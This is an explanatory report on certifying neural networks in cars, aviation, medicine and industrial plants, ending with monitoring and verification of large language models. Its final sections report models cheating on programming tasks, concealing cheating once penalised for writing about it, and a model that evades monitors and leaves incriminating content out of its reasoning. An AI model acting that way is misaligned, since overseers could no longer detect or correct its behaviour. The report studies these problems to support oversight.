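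The system examines 12 camera images of each sign and reports the sign if the network finds it in at least six, so it misses a sign only if the network fails on seven or more. If the network misses 10% of images at random, the binomial formula gives a 0.00005 probability of missing a sign, well within the target of 1 in 5,000. Pai calculates that the system would still meet the target if the network missed 12.4% of images, and sets the requirement at 10%. Checking the network's error rate with a suitable margin takes at least 26,393 independent images.

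This depends on the errors being independent, and Pai says they are not. The 12 images show the same sign seconds apart, so low sun that hides it in one will probably hide it in the next. In the extreme case, the network would miss 10% of signs in all 12 images and find the rest in all 12. It would still meet the 10% requirement, but the system would miss one sign in ten, 500 times the limit. Pai argues that the independence assumption is acceptable for setting the requirement but not for verifying that a system meets it.

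Engineers can avoid the assumption by testing the whole system on encounters with signs instead of on images. By the 3/n rule, the system must handle about 15,000 separate encounters without a miss. Such a test is expensive but possible, because the reliability target is modest.

### Is a better record than people's enough?

Some people think driverless cars should be accepted without proof if their record is clearly better than that of human drivers. People get driving licences after a short test, without any proof about their brains. Delay also leads to more deaths. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Kalra and her RAND colleague David Groves compared many possible futures and found that allowing driverless cars once they are slightly safer than people usually saves more lives than waiting until they are nearly perfect. By Waymo's count, its cars have already prevented 841 injury crashes.

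Others also want an argument based on the system's design. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) holds that no system is dependable in every respect, so developers must state exactly what they claim for a system and support that claim with evidence. An average crash rate supports only one such claim.

The case for a design argument is strongest for failures that many cars share. Human drivers mostly make their mistakes separately, but Waymo runs more than 4,000 cars on much the same software. When a power cut put out traffic lights in San Francisco in December 2025, many of its cars stopped in the streets at the same time. Suppose a faulty update caused a disaster that killed 200 people once every 10 billion miles on average. That would add an average of two deaths per 100 million miles, nearly twice the human rate, yet a fleet would have a 97% chance of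 driving 271 million miles without such a disaster. To judge whether one is possible, engineers have to study the design, including how updates reach the cars and what the cars do when they lose their connection.

A crash record also comes too late to inform the decision to start. Before Waymo's cars had driven their first few million miles without a driver, someone had to decide on other grounds that they were safe enough to do so. The record is now better evidence about injuries in cities where the cars already operate than any argument about the design could be. People still have to rely mainly on the design when judging rare disasters, new places and major changes to the software.

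The standards for road vehicles combine the two kinds of evidence. UL 4600, which the American safety organisation Underwriters Laboratories first published in 2020, asks developers of driverless vehicles for a safety case. This is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is acceptably safe for its intended use. The standard doesn't require a specific number of test miles. ISO/PAS 8800, an international specification from 2024, covers the trained components of road vehicles, including the data for training and testing them.

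UL 4600 also calls for developers to keep checking the claims in the safety case against what happens on the road. If a claim is that the cars always stop for school buses, a single failure to stop is evidence against that claim, even if nobody is hurt.

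## How do safety-critical industries decide whether to accept a neural network?

Driverless car makers have some freedom in how they argue that their cars are safe. Aircraft makers have much less, because their software has to pass a long list of fixed checks. Neural networks fail some of these checks, so regulators and manufacturers are working out replacements for them. Medical regulators mostly avoided the problem by asking for clinical results. Engineers still keep networks out of the systems that prevent disasters in chemical plants and nuclear reactors.

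### How aviation matches evidence to harm

Before engineers write software for an aircraft, they work out the worst that could happen if the software's function failed. The severity of that outcome sets the software's level under DO-178C.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Failures allowed per flight hour | Objectives to meet | Code the tests must cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 1 in a billion | 71 | Every statement, decision and condition (MC/DC) |
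| B | Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | 69 | Every statement and decision |
| C | Major | 1 in 100,000 | 62 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 1 in 1,000 | 26 | No requirement |
| E | None | No limit | 0 | No requirement |

The largest step is from Level D to Level C. At Level C, developers must also write low-level requirements, which are detailed enough for a programmer to turn directly into code, and trace the code back to them. A network's weights are not derived from such requirements, which is why Dmitriev and colleagues stopped at Level D.

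The failure rates in the table apply to a whole function, such as warning the pilots of a fault, and not to its software alone. Engineers don't normally estimate a separate failure rate for conventional code in the safety analysis. A mistake in the code is either there or not, so they follow a process strict enough to make serious mistakes unlikely.

That reasoning doesn't work for a network known to make mistakes. If a sign detector misses one image in ten, the safety analysis has to include that error rate. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by SAE International and EUROCAE, which are writing a standard for such systems, calls safety in machine learning "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". It also treats a deployed model as either correct or incorrect, like any other software. The two views are compatible if "correct" means that the model reaches a stated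 performance, such as finding the sign in 90% of images.

Even at Level C, a network that examines one image a second could make only one mistake in 360 million images if any mistake would cause a major failure. Perception networks make far more mistakes than that, so the rest of the system has to keep nearly all of them from causing a failure, for instance by combining many images or checking the result against another sensor.

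### Learning assurance and the W-shaped process

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) replaces the missing checks with what it calls learning assurance. Engineers usually draw aircraft software development as a V, with the steps from requirements to code going down the left side and the tests, from small parts to the whole system, going up the right. In 2020 EASA and the Swiss company Daedalean added a second V for training, making the drawing a W.

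One worked example in EASA's 2024 concept paper is a network that helps pilots land by finding the runway in a camera image. The process for such a network goes roughly as follows.

1. Engineers state what the network must do and in which conditions, such as the types of runway, the light, the weather and the angles of approach.
2. They collect and label images, show that the images cover those conditions, and set some aside for testing.
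3. They choose the network's design and the training method, and train it.
4. They test the trained model on the images they set aside, and check how well it copes with noise and other disturbances.
5. They convert the model to run on the aircraft's own computer. This may involve rounding the weights to 8 bits, which can change the answers.
6. They test the converted model again, on that computer.
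7. Other engineers check the data and the training independently, and the team confirms that the finished part meets the requirements from the first step.

The middle peak of the W is the fourth step, where engineers verify a model that exists only on a development computer.

The data play much of the role that source code plays in DO-178C. A reviewer asks which operating condition an image represents, much as they would ask which requirement a line of code serves, and checks whether any condition lacks images. The images never cover every combination of conditions. Ten conditions with five settings each give about 9.8 million combinations, so engineers have to decide which ones they can leave thinly covered.

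EASA's *Artificial Intelligence* describes a two-year research project, MLEAP, in which Airbus Protect and two French partners looked for concrete methods to meet these objectives. They studied how to judge whether data are complete and representative, whether a model will perform as well on new inputs, and how robust it is. A regulator can easily ask for evidence on all of these, but it also has to agree with the developer on how much is enough.

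Learning assurance is not yet a rule, and EASA states in its 2024 concept paper that the paper is not definitive guidance. Learning assurance can still affect projects, since EASA reported in 2023 that it was already applying its first two concept papers through special conditions, which are extra requirements for a design that existing rules don't cover.

### EASA's levels and its rule proposals

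EASA also sorts applications by how much they leave to the machine. In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) gives four levels:

- Level 0: the system gathers and analyses information automatically, with no direct user and no link to a decision.
- Level 1: it helps a person gather information, analyse it or decide.
- Level 2: it makes decisions or acts by itself while a person oversees it.
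- Level 3: it operates with little or no human intervention at the time.

These levels measure a tool's autonomy but not the harm its failure could cause, which DO-178C's letters measure. A tool that suggests a radio frequency and a tool that shows the pilot where the runway is can both be at Level 1, but an error in the second could contribute to a crash. Regulators therefore need both scales to decide how much evidence to ask for.

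On 10 November 2025 EASA published its first regulatory proposal on AI, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. It contains detailed specifications for AI assurance, human factors and ethics, and responds to the requirements for high-risk systems in the European Union's AI Act. Bailey reports in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* that the proposal covers data-driven systems and prepares for rules on assistance (Level 1) and human-AI teaming (Level 2). The specifications are generic, and EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to build them into the rules for each part of aviation.

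*EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that that second proposal had not appeared by 10 September 2026. Comments on the first had closed in March, but EASA had not yet published its responses. A company that wants a network approved in Europe therefore still has to negotiate requirements for its own project.

On 3 June 2026, EASA published Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, which extends its guidance to harder cases, and took comments until 12 August. The new issue adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which reasons from written rules. EASA (2026) says it also explores Level 3, including operations where the responsible person is at a remote site or not present at all. This is the last concept paper in EASA's current plan, but it is exploratory and does not indicate that approval of such systems is near.

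The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, considers "black box" systems unsuitable when nobody can understand or track their inputs, processing and decisions, according to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*. Pilots have jobs at stake in advanced automation, but their objection still deserves an answer. Taken literally, it would rule out the runway-finding network in EASA's own example, because nobody can follow how its weights produce an answer. EASA asks only for an explanation that suits the situation. A pilot may need to know that the network's output is uncertain or that fog has put it outside the conditions it was tested in, and engineers can provide that information without explaining the weights.

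Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* lists applications that companies bring to EASA: spotting other aircraft, runways, debris on the ground and obstacles on a drone's landing pad. Most of these rely on computer vision, where there is usually no conventional program to use instead, which is why EASA doesn't simply refuse neural networks.

### The FAA and the delayed industry standard

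In its 2024 roadmap, the FAA, the American aviation regulator, distinguishes learned AI, whose weights stay fixed after training, from learning AI, which keeps changing in service. The FAA intends to begin with learned AI in low-risk uses and to rely on industry standards where it can. It also asks engineers not to describe AI as if it were a person, because the people who design and operate a system remain responsible for what it does.

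The FAA and EASA are trying to keep their approaches aligned. In June 2026 they announced that their leaders would regularly review certification methods and flight-deck automation (Ryan, 2026, *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals*). Neither agency has settled the technical questions. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a report in the US transport department's research library, still describes uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence.

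Both regulators are waiting for a standard called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. SAE International and EUROCAE, the standards bodies developing it, set up a joint committee in 2019. In the draft they presented in August 2025, engineers group the trained model and the processing of its data into a "machine learning constituent" and apply learning assurance to it. Existing standards continue to cover the rest of the aircraft.

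The first edition covers only models that learned from labelled examples before delivery and do not change afterwards. Developers can't use it for anything above Level C. It also leaves out information security and human factors, which is a serious gap, because many of the first applications will advise pilots, and the safety of those applications depends on how pilots respond.

The standard is also late. The first SAE ballot produced about 1,800 comments. The committee aimed to publish in June 2026, but in late October EUROCAE's *WG-114* still listed ED-324 as a draft, with a target date of 31 December. A study of what reinforcement learning would require is due in June 2027.

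Aviation has difficulty accepting the models in the first edition because nobody can trace their weights to requirements. The same EUROCAE page describes AI systems as having "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities", and *Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* (2026) notes that existing standards assume deterministic behaviour. But non-determinism doesn't explain the difficulty with these models, because their weights are fixed and engineers can make their answers repeatable.

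### What researchers have shown at low criticality

In 2023, Dmitriev and several colleagues followed their Level D study with a Level C design for a system that reads airport signs. Aviation guidelines let two sufficiently independent components, each developed to Level D, share a Level C function, so the researchers used two networks with different designs. Their argument works only if the two networks rarely fail on the same signs.

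*Approach Towards Semi-Automated Certification for Low Criticality ML-Enabled Airborne Applications* (Sridhar, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) proposes automating much of the work at Level D. The case study is a network that recognises military and civilian vehicles from a surveillance aircraft. Automated tests and human reviewers score each activity, and a weighted average of the scores is the final mark out of 100. A mark of 80 or more counts as "strong assurance".

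The tests found that accuracy fell with noise and in changed surroundings, that users had trouble interpreting the system's decisions in fast-moving scenes, and that the team had no structured process for updating the model after certification. An average score can hide such problems. If development, quality assurance and configuration management each scored 100 and verification only 20, with equal weights, the total would be 80. Under DO-178C, a developer has to meet every objective that applies, so good documentation cannot make up for a failed test. No regulator has approved the averaging approach, and its weights would need much more justification before one could.

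The tools that prepare a network for an aircraft are another obstacle. Faure-Gignoux, Delmas and colleagues at Airbus and the French research centre ONERA wanted to run networks on a chip that speeds up matrix multiplication (*Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator*, 2025). The usual compiler for the chip, TVM, does not comply with aviation rules, and it transforms a network in so many ways that engineers have trouble tracing the result back to the original. The researchers wrote a new compiler that works in separate steps and saves intermediate results that a reviewer can inspect. It pads each matrix with zeros to a size the chip can handle, cuts it into blocks and writes the blocks out in binary.

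The demonstration used LeNet-5, a digit-reading network from the 1990s with about 60,000 weights, and ran only in simulation. The work recovers part of the lost traceability because a reviewer can follow each weight from the trained model to the chip, but not back to a requirement.

EASA says a tool may not need qualification (approval of the tool itself) if engineers fully and independently verify its output. A neural network that suggests test cases could therefore be used in aircraft development long before a neural network flies the aircraft.

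At Levels A and B, neural networks still lack low-level requirements, and nobody has agreed on a replacement that would satisfy a reviewer. Statistical testing is also much harder, because moving from Level C to Level B raises the necessary failure-free hours from 300,000 to 30 million. A fleet or a good simulator might supply 300,000 hours, but 30 million is out of reach for a new design. Engineers can still use a network in these more critical functions if a conventional component limits the harm its failures can do.

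### Medicine accepts results without an explanation

Doctors have long used treatments without knowing why they work. For decades they prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder because trials showed that it was effective, though they didn't know how it worked. The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine should treat opaque software the same way, and prefer a reliable model without an explanation to a less accurate one with a plausible explanation.

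The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) broadly follows this approach. In 1995 it approved PAPNET, which used a neural network to recheck cervical smears, and by mid-2025 its list of AI-enabled devices had passed 1,200, about three-quarters of them for radiology. American law does give some weight to explanations. It exempts certain software that advises doctors from regulation as a medical device if the doctor can independently review the basis for its advice. An opaque model doesn't qualify for this exemption, so the FDA regulates it as a medical device.

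IDx-DR, which the FDA authorised in 2018, is an example of a system supported by strong evidence. It checks photographs of the retina for diabetic damage and determines whether to refer the patient to a specialist, without a doctor interpreting the picture. Its developer tested it on 900 patients at ten primary-care sites and compared its results with those of expert readers who had more detailed images. The system detected about 87% of the patients with more than mild disease and correctly cleared about 90% of the others.

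A device that misses one in eight cases of diabetic eye disease would not be accepted if it were a critical aircraft system, but the FDA can accept it because the law requires the agency to weigh a device's probable benefit against its probable risk. Many people with diabetes don't see an eye doctor every year. If half of all people with diabetes do, and the doctors miss nothing, they find 50 of every 100 cases. The device would find 87 if everyone with diabetes used it at their regular clinic.

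### How approved models can change

A manufacturer normally needs a new FDA review before it makes a significant change to a medical device. This is a problem for makers of neural networks, who want to retrain them as new data arrive. In 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to approve future changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. The plan describes the intended changes, how each one will be made and tested, and their possible risks and benefits.

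Suppose a network looks for strokes in brain scans. Its plan might allow the manufacturer to retrain it on images from new scanners, and to release the new version without another application if it finds at least 90 of 100 strokes in scans kept apart from the training data. Otherwise, the old version stays in use. Using the network to look for tumours would still need a new application, because that would change its purpose.

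The test has to be large enough to trust. A version that finds only 85% of strokes in the long run would pass this test by luck about one time in ten. If the manufacturer tried five such versions, each on a fresh set of 100 scans, the chance that at least one would pass is about 40%. Reviewers therefore have to check how many attempts a plan allows and who controls the test data, as well as the pass mark.

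Change control plans give medicine a legal way to update a model repeatedly based on its measured performance. Aviation doesn't yet have an equivalent. The plans also let the manufacturer judge its own updates, so they work only if the original plan is good.

### How good is the clinical evidence?

Few devices have evidence as strong as IDx-DR's. Most reach the market through the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, often without a new clinical trial. In 2021 Eric Wu, James Zou and colleagues at Stanford University examined public summaries for 130 AI devices and found that 126 had been evaluated only retrospectively, by running the software on old records. For 93 of the devices, the summary reported no evaluation at more than one site. The team also trained networks to detect collapsed lungs and found that they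 were less accurate at hospitals other than the one that supplied the training images.

In 2024 Sammy Chouffani El Fassi and colleagues looked at 521 authorised devices and found no published clinical validation for about 43% of them. Only 22 had been through a randomised trial. A hospital choosing between the devices therefore often can't see the evidence, though manufacturers may have tested them and sent the FDA data that they never published. In 2025 Tinglong Dai of Johns Hopkins University and colleagues linked 60 of 950 AI devices to 182 recalls, about 43% of which came within a year of authorisation.

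Some AI systems have done well in good trials. In the Swedish MASAI trial, more than 100,000 women were screened for breast cancer, and radiologists had help from an AI system for half of them. The group with AI had 29% more cancers detected at screening, and the radiologists needed 44% fewer readings of the scans. The extra cancers could have been harmless, so the researchers also counted cancers that appeared between screenings. These were no more common with AI, at 1.55 per 1,000 women compared with 1.76 without it.

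A doctor checking the software's output is a weaker safeguard than one might expect. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. The radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, but when it was wrong, accuracy fell to about 20% for inexperienced radiologists and about 45% for very experienced ones. If people tend to accept the software's mistakes, their review adds much less safety than their accuracy when working alone would suggest. EASA makes the same point about pilots, warning that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough.

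### Chemical plants

In a chemical plant, a safety instrumented function is an automatic action that makes the plant safe, such as closing a valve when the pressure gets too high. Fink, Adiego and colleagues point out in *Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN* that IEC 61511, the international standard for these functions, does not consider neural networks. IEC 61508, the broader standard it is based on, lists the use of AI to correct faults as "not recommended" for all but the lowest of its four safety levels.

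This caution arises because a network would add doubt to a task that people already know how to do, not because the reliability targets are extreme. At the lowest level, a function may fail on up to one demand in ten, and at the next on up to one in 100. Showing that a function meets even the second target takes only about 300 realistic tests without a failure, far fewer than a critical aircraft function would need. An engineer can meet either target with a pressure sensor, a simple comparison and a valve, and can explain the whole arrangement on one page.

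Networks are more useful outside the safety functions. CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, has studied a network that imitates a slower, optimisation-based controller for its large cooling towers. Fink and colleagues describe how CERN's engineers turn a safety requirement into a property that a verifier can check. A safety engineer identifies the danger, a control engineer translates it into limits such as a maximum temperature, and a specialist in formal methods writes those limits as mathematics. They often have to repeat the process several times because they understand the same terms differently.

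One question at CERN was whether the network could ever choose a fan speed within a given range. The engineers used the verifier to try to prove that it never does. Any counterexample was an input for which the network chose a speed in that range. Such questions concern a single step, and the tools from the verification competition can answer many of them.

A rule such as "the water never gets hotter than 60 °C" is harder to verify. Even if the fan always runs at full speed above 55 °C, the water may still pass 60 °C if it heats quickly and the fan takes time to act. The verifier has to follow the network and the tower together through many steps, and errors in its bounds build up at each one. Fink and colleagues write that most methods of this kind don't scale to large networks. Engineers can also try to find a mathematical barrier that the temperature can never cross, but this is still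 a research problem for large networks.

In 2001 Paulo Lisboa of Liverpool John Moores University reviewed safety-related neural networks for the UK's Health and Safety Executive and found that industry was already using them. He was concerned with whether the data were representative and how a system would recognise an input unlike anything in its training. Verifiers are much better now, but both concerns are still central to EASA's guidance.

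### Nuclear power

Nuclear regulators are cautious about all software in reactor protection. Britain's Sizewell B reactor, which started up in 1995, was built with a computer-based shutdown system and a second, simpler one that didn't depend on software. Regulators would be at least as suspicious of a neural network as they were of that conventional program.

The nuclear regulators of Canada, Britain and the United States published a joint paper on AI in 2024. They advise developers to consider how much harm a failure could do and how much autonomy the system has, and to use established engineering methods to contain failures. The paper sets out principles but does not create a route to approval. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission had published its own scale of autonomy in 2023, ranging from systems that offer insights to people to machines that act without human intervention.

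Early uses of AI in nuclear plants are far from the reactor controls. In 2024, the Diablo Canyon plant in California announced an AI system for searching its huge archive of technical documents. The system can't move the control rods, but if it misses a document, an engineer may waste time or overlook something important.

### Do regulators demand the same safety by different evidence?

The fields differ in more than their attitude to opaque software.

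| Field | Worst failure | Human fallback | Can people measure the benefit? | Cost of doing without a network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airliners | Hundreds of deaths | Pilots, if they have time to react | Seldom, because accidents are rare | Low for existing functions, high for camera-based or pilotless flight |
| Medical imaging | Harm to one patient at a time, but possibly to many patients | Usually a doctor, who may defer to the software | Yes, in trials | High where specialists are scarce |
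| Chemical plant protection | Explosion or toxic release | Operators, often too slow | Seldom, because emergencies are rare | Low |
| Reactor protection | Large release of radioactivity | Operators, often too slow | Seldom, because emergencies are rare | Low |

Regulators often say that they want the same safety from a network as from a program but will accept different evidence for it. EASA, for example, says that AI "cannot lower safety expectations". This describes the middle of aviation's criticality scale fairly well. A Level C function has the same permitted failure rate whether a network or a program performs it, and the draft ED-324 replaces checks on code with checks on data and performance.

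Aviation's draft standard doesn't apply above Level C, and developers have no alternative form of evidence to provide there. In chemical plants, the standards discourage networks even where ordinary testing could show that a network meets the reliability target, so the targets alone can't explain the discouragement. Existing methods are cheap and work well, so a plant owner gains little by arguing for a network, and nobody has had a strong reason to write rules for one.

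Medicine sometimes accepts weaker evidence, such as retrospective results from one hospital, which do not show that a device will help patients elsewhere. The FDA's 510(k) route applies to conventional devices too, so the agency isn't being especially lenient towards AI. A committee of the US Institute of Medicine concluded in 2011 that this route was not designed to establish whether a device is safe and effective. However, a network is more likely than a conventional device to behave differently when it is moved to another hospital.

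Military test flights also go ahead on less evidence. In 2022 and 2023 the US Air Force and the research agency DARPA let machine-learning programs fly a modified F-16, including in mock dogfights, and changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 flights. No airline could work this way, but these flights carried no passengers, and the pilots on board had trained for the risk and could take over.

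Aviation and medical regulators also weigh benefits differently. The FDA can weigh the strokes a network detects against those it misses. An aircraft function has to stay below its permitted failure rate however many accidents it prevents, even though EASA notes that some AI applications reduce risks in ways that conventional methods can't. A network flying an airliner could prevent ten crashes for every one it caused and still fail certification if it caused crashes more often than once in a billion flight hours.

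Warning systems partly avoid this problem. A system that warns pilots of high ground can prevent a catastrophe, yet regulators let its makers develop the software to Level C because the pilots can still fly the aircraft if the warning fails. A network that only warns could therefore be used in the cockpit under the draft standard, even though one that steers could not. Its value would depend on whether pilots heed it when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong, which the first edition of ED-324 does not cover.

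## What can be assured about large general-purpose models?

A network that finds runways or checks retinas has one job, so its makers can define what counts as a mistake and count how often it happens. People ask a large language model to write software, explain a diagnosis or carry out tasks on other computers for hours. Nobody can list everything such a model will be used for, and the methods described so far mostly depend on such a list.

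### Why the methods for small networks do not carry over

The most obvious obstacle to verification is size, since large language models can have over a thousand times as many weights as the largest network in the verification competition. For some idealised transformers, no procedure can decide even whether they accept any text.

Even a faster verifier would need a property to prove, and robustness to small input changes suits images better than text. An image of a pedestrian still shows a pedestrian after every pixel changes slightly. In text, the smallest change is one token, and adding "not" to a sentence can reverse the right answer.

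Harm is also hard to define as a property of the output, because it depends on how the output is used. A list of cleaning products that are dangerous to mix can help a parent prevent an accident or help someone poison another person. Developers write their rules in ordinary language and use people or another model to judge whether an answer breaks them. A verifier that used such a judge as its specification would inherit the judge's mistakes.

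Many models now act as agents, which means they send commands to other programs. Whether deleting a folder does serious harm depends on whether a copy exists, so a proof that the command is safe would have to cover the computers it reaches as well as the model.

Small error rates matter more in long tasks. If an agent has a 0.1% chance of doing something harmful at each step, independently of the others, it has a 63% chance of doing so at least once in 1,000 steps. To bring that below 1%, the rate per step would have to be about one in 100,000. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks. During limited internal use, the model failed in ways the company's existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from those failures, and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions.

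### Reasoning in text and reasoning in vectors

Many current models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A person or another model can check these steps for signs of trouble, such as a plan to cheat on a test.

A model has to do long calculations partly in the text it writes. A transformer produces each token by passing vectors (long lists of numbers) through a fixed stack of layers. It can reuse these vectors when producing later tokens, but only in layers above the ones that produced them. If a calculation needs more consecutive steps than the model has layers, the model must therefore write some of the results as tokens.

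Writing intermediate results as text is inefficient because a token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits, while a vector of 4,096 16-bit numbers takes up 65,536 bits. One way to avoid this limit is recurrent depth, in which the model runs the same layers several times before it produces a token. With 50 layers and four passes, a calculation can take 200 steps without leaving any text to read.

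Fortune (2026) describes reports that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, uses recurrent depth. The design is more efficient, but part of the reasoning happens outside natural language. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and several colleagues said that the original report, in The Information, had caused undue alarm and that the company had limited its use of the design.

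Developers can also use more computing to make models easier to monitor. Melody Guan and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2025 that models were usually easier to monitor when they reasoned for longer. A smaller model that reasons for longer can sometimes match a larger one and be easier to monitor, but it uses more computing per answer.

### How far can people trust written reasoning?

A chain of thought is faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this by adding hints to multiple-choice questions. When a model changed its answer to match the hint, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1's did 39% of the time.

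These figures probably understate how useful the written reasoning is for catching serious misbehaviour. A model can follow a hint without working anything out, so it doesn't need to mention the hint in its reasoning. Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind found in 2025 that when a task was hard enough to require written steps, the steps usually revealed what the model was doing. The same year, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI compared two automatic monitors on programming tasks where a model sometimes cheated. The monitor that could read the model's reasoning caught 95% of the cheating, compared with 60% for the one that saw only its actions.

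To assure a model, people mainly need to know whether a monitor would notice a problem. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) calls this monitorability and defines it as how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. A chain of thought can omit a great deal and still be enough for a monitor to detect these problems reliably.

Monitorability can also get worse from one model to the next. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over what appeared in its reasoning and was less likely to include incriminating information. It sometimes avoided detection when testers told it to. OpenAI found no sign of hidden messages in ordinary-looking text, and infers that the risk may be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning. The Stack's *OpenAI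 admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model card as reporting lower monitorability at most output lengths, so shorter reasoning cannot fully explain the decline.

The same overview reports that Astra is better aligned, meaning that it follows its developers' intentions more closely. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, it received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. This is encouraging but hard to interpret, because Astra is also harder to monitor. If a monitor caught 90% of Sol's misbehaviour and 45% of Astra's, the flags would halve even if the two models misbehaved equally often. The overview gives no figure for the drop in monitorability, so outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement is real.

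Pachocki co-wrote a 2025 paper that called the chain of thought a "fragile" means of oversight, according to Gizmodo. One reason is that training can weaken the connection between a model's written reasoning and its behaviour. If developers penalise a model for writing about cheating, it may stop writing about it but continue to cheat. OpenAI therefore recommends that the automatic graders used in training should not see the reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

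### What interpretability can establish

Interpretability researchers study a model's internal vectors directly, so they don't depend on what the model writes. They look for patterns, called features, that tend to appear with a particular concept, and then change a feature to see whether the output changes as expected.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how features influence one another in Claude 3.5 Haiku. To name the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model first activated features for Texas and then features for Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model used the intermediate step and did not simply recall the answer.

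They also studied how the model adds 36 and 59. One path estimated the answer while another worked out its last digit. When asked how it had got 95, the model described the school method of carrying the one, but interpretability had shown that it didn't compute the answer that way.

Each of these findings concerns a small set of prompts. The researchers said their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it explained only part of the mechanism. A claim that a model never does something needs evidence about prompts nobody has examined.

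### Compact proofs

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, used an explanation of how a network works to prove a result about its behavior on all inputs. They trained a very small transformer to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. There are 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs, few enough to test them all. They trained the model from 151 random starting points, and the trained models were right 99.92% of the time on average.

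One study found that the models pay more attention to larger numbers and copy the number that gets the most. A number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as a number 1 smaller, so 50 gets about 40 times as much as 47.

This explanation leads to a shorter proof. For the input 20, 35, 50, 10, the proof uses simpler inputs that have 50 as the largest number and 10 as the last, but contain only one of 20 and 35. If the model outputs 50 for all of these, it must also output 50 for the original, because of how attention averages its inputs. A computer then has to check only inputs with up to three different numbers. The shortest proofs go further by grouping all numbers well below the largest and assuming the worst case for them.

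| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | About 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check inputs with up to three different numbers | About 34 million | 95.31% |
| Also group the small numbers | About 2 million | 70.2% |

The middle proof takes about four million times less work than trying every input and loses less than five percentage points. The last proof cuts the work by another factor of 16 but loses another 25 points.

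Much of that loss arises because the proof takes the worst case of each part of the model separately, even when two parts depend on the same number. Interval arithmetic gives loose bounds for the same reason. Gross and colleagues reduced the loss by moving the average effect of that number from one part to the other before taking the worst case. Without that step, the shortest proof would have guaranteed only 34.9%.

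The bounds also measure how good an explanation is. Among proofs of similar length, the guarantee tended to be higher when the model fitted the explanation more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore presents compact proofs as a test for any explanation of how a network works. In 2024 Wilson Wu and colleagues applied the test to small networks that combine two rearrangements of five objects. Their explanation gave a proof that was about three times faster than trying every pair and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. Earlier published explanations gave no useful guarantee, which suggests they had missed something important.

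Small unexplained errors are the main obstacle to larger proofs. In a real network they mostly cancel, but unless we can explain why, a proof must allow for the worst case, in which they all add up. When Gross and colleagues simplified several matrices in their model separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual one, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel, and suggest settling for arguments about typical errors, which could be much shorter but would not be proofs.

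The task of finding the largest of four numbers also has an exact specification. Even if we completely understood a chatbot's mechanism, we would still lack an exact specification of good medical advice.

### Guaranteed safe AI

David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, among them the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, proposed a different way to get guarantees in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). Their approach has three parts:

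- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings
- a safety specification, which states mathematically which effects are acceptable
- a verifier, which produces a checkable certificate that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

For an electricity grid, the world model would contain the equations for power flow and a range of possible demand. The specification might be that no line carries more than its rated load. An AI system could propose which power stations to run, and the verifier would accept a plan only with a proof that the plan keeps every line within its limit. Nobody would have to understand how the AI system found the plan. The guarantee may also be probabilistic, such as less than one overload in a million hours.

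The braking monitor described earlier is a small version of this idea. Dalrymple and colleagues hope to extend it to far more capable systems and much larger parts of the world.

Critics doubt that anyone can write the world model. Andrew Dickson argued in a 2024 essay, *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, that proofs apply to symbols, and that people can't write down all the relevant rules of the physical world or measure its state completely enough. For instance, proving that a new molecule is harmless would require a far better model of the human body than biologists have.

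A defender can reply that a world model can be inexact as long as it includes everything that could happen, just as a braking monitor can assume the road is wet. This answers the objection for machines whose behaviour engineers can bound. But a model of a human body or a society that allowed for everything would probably rule out almost every action, including useful ones.

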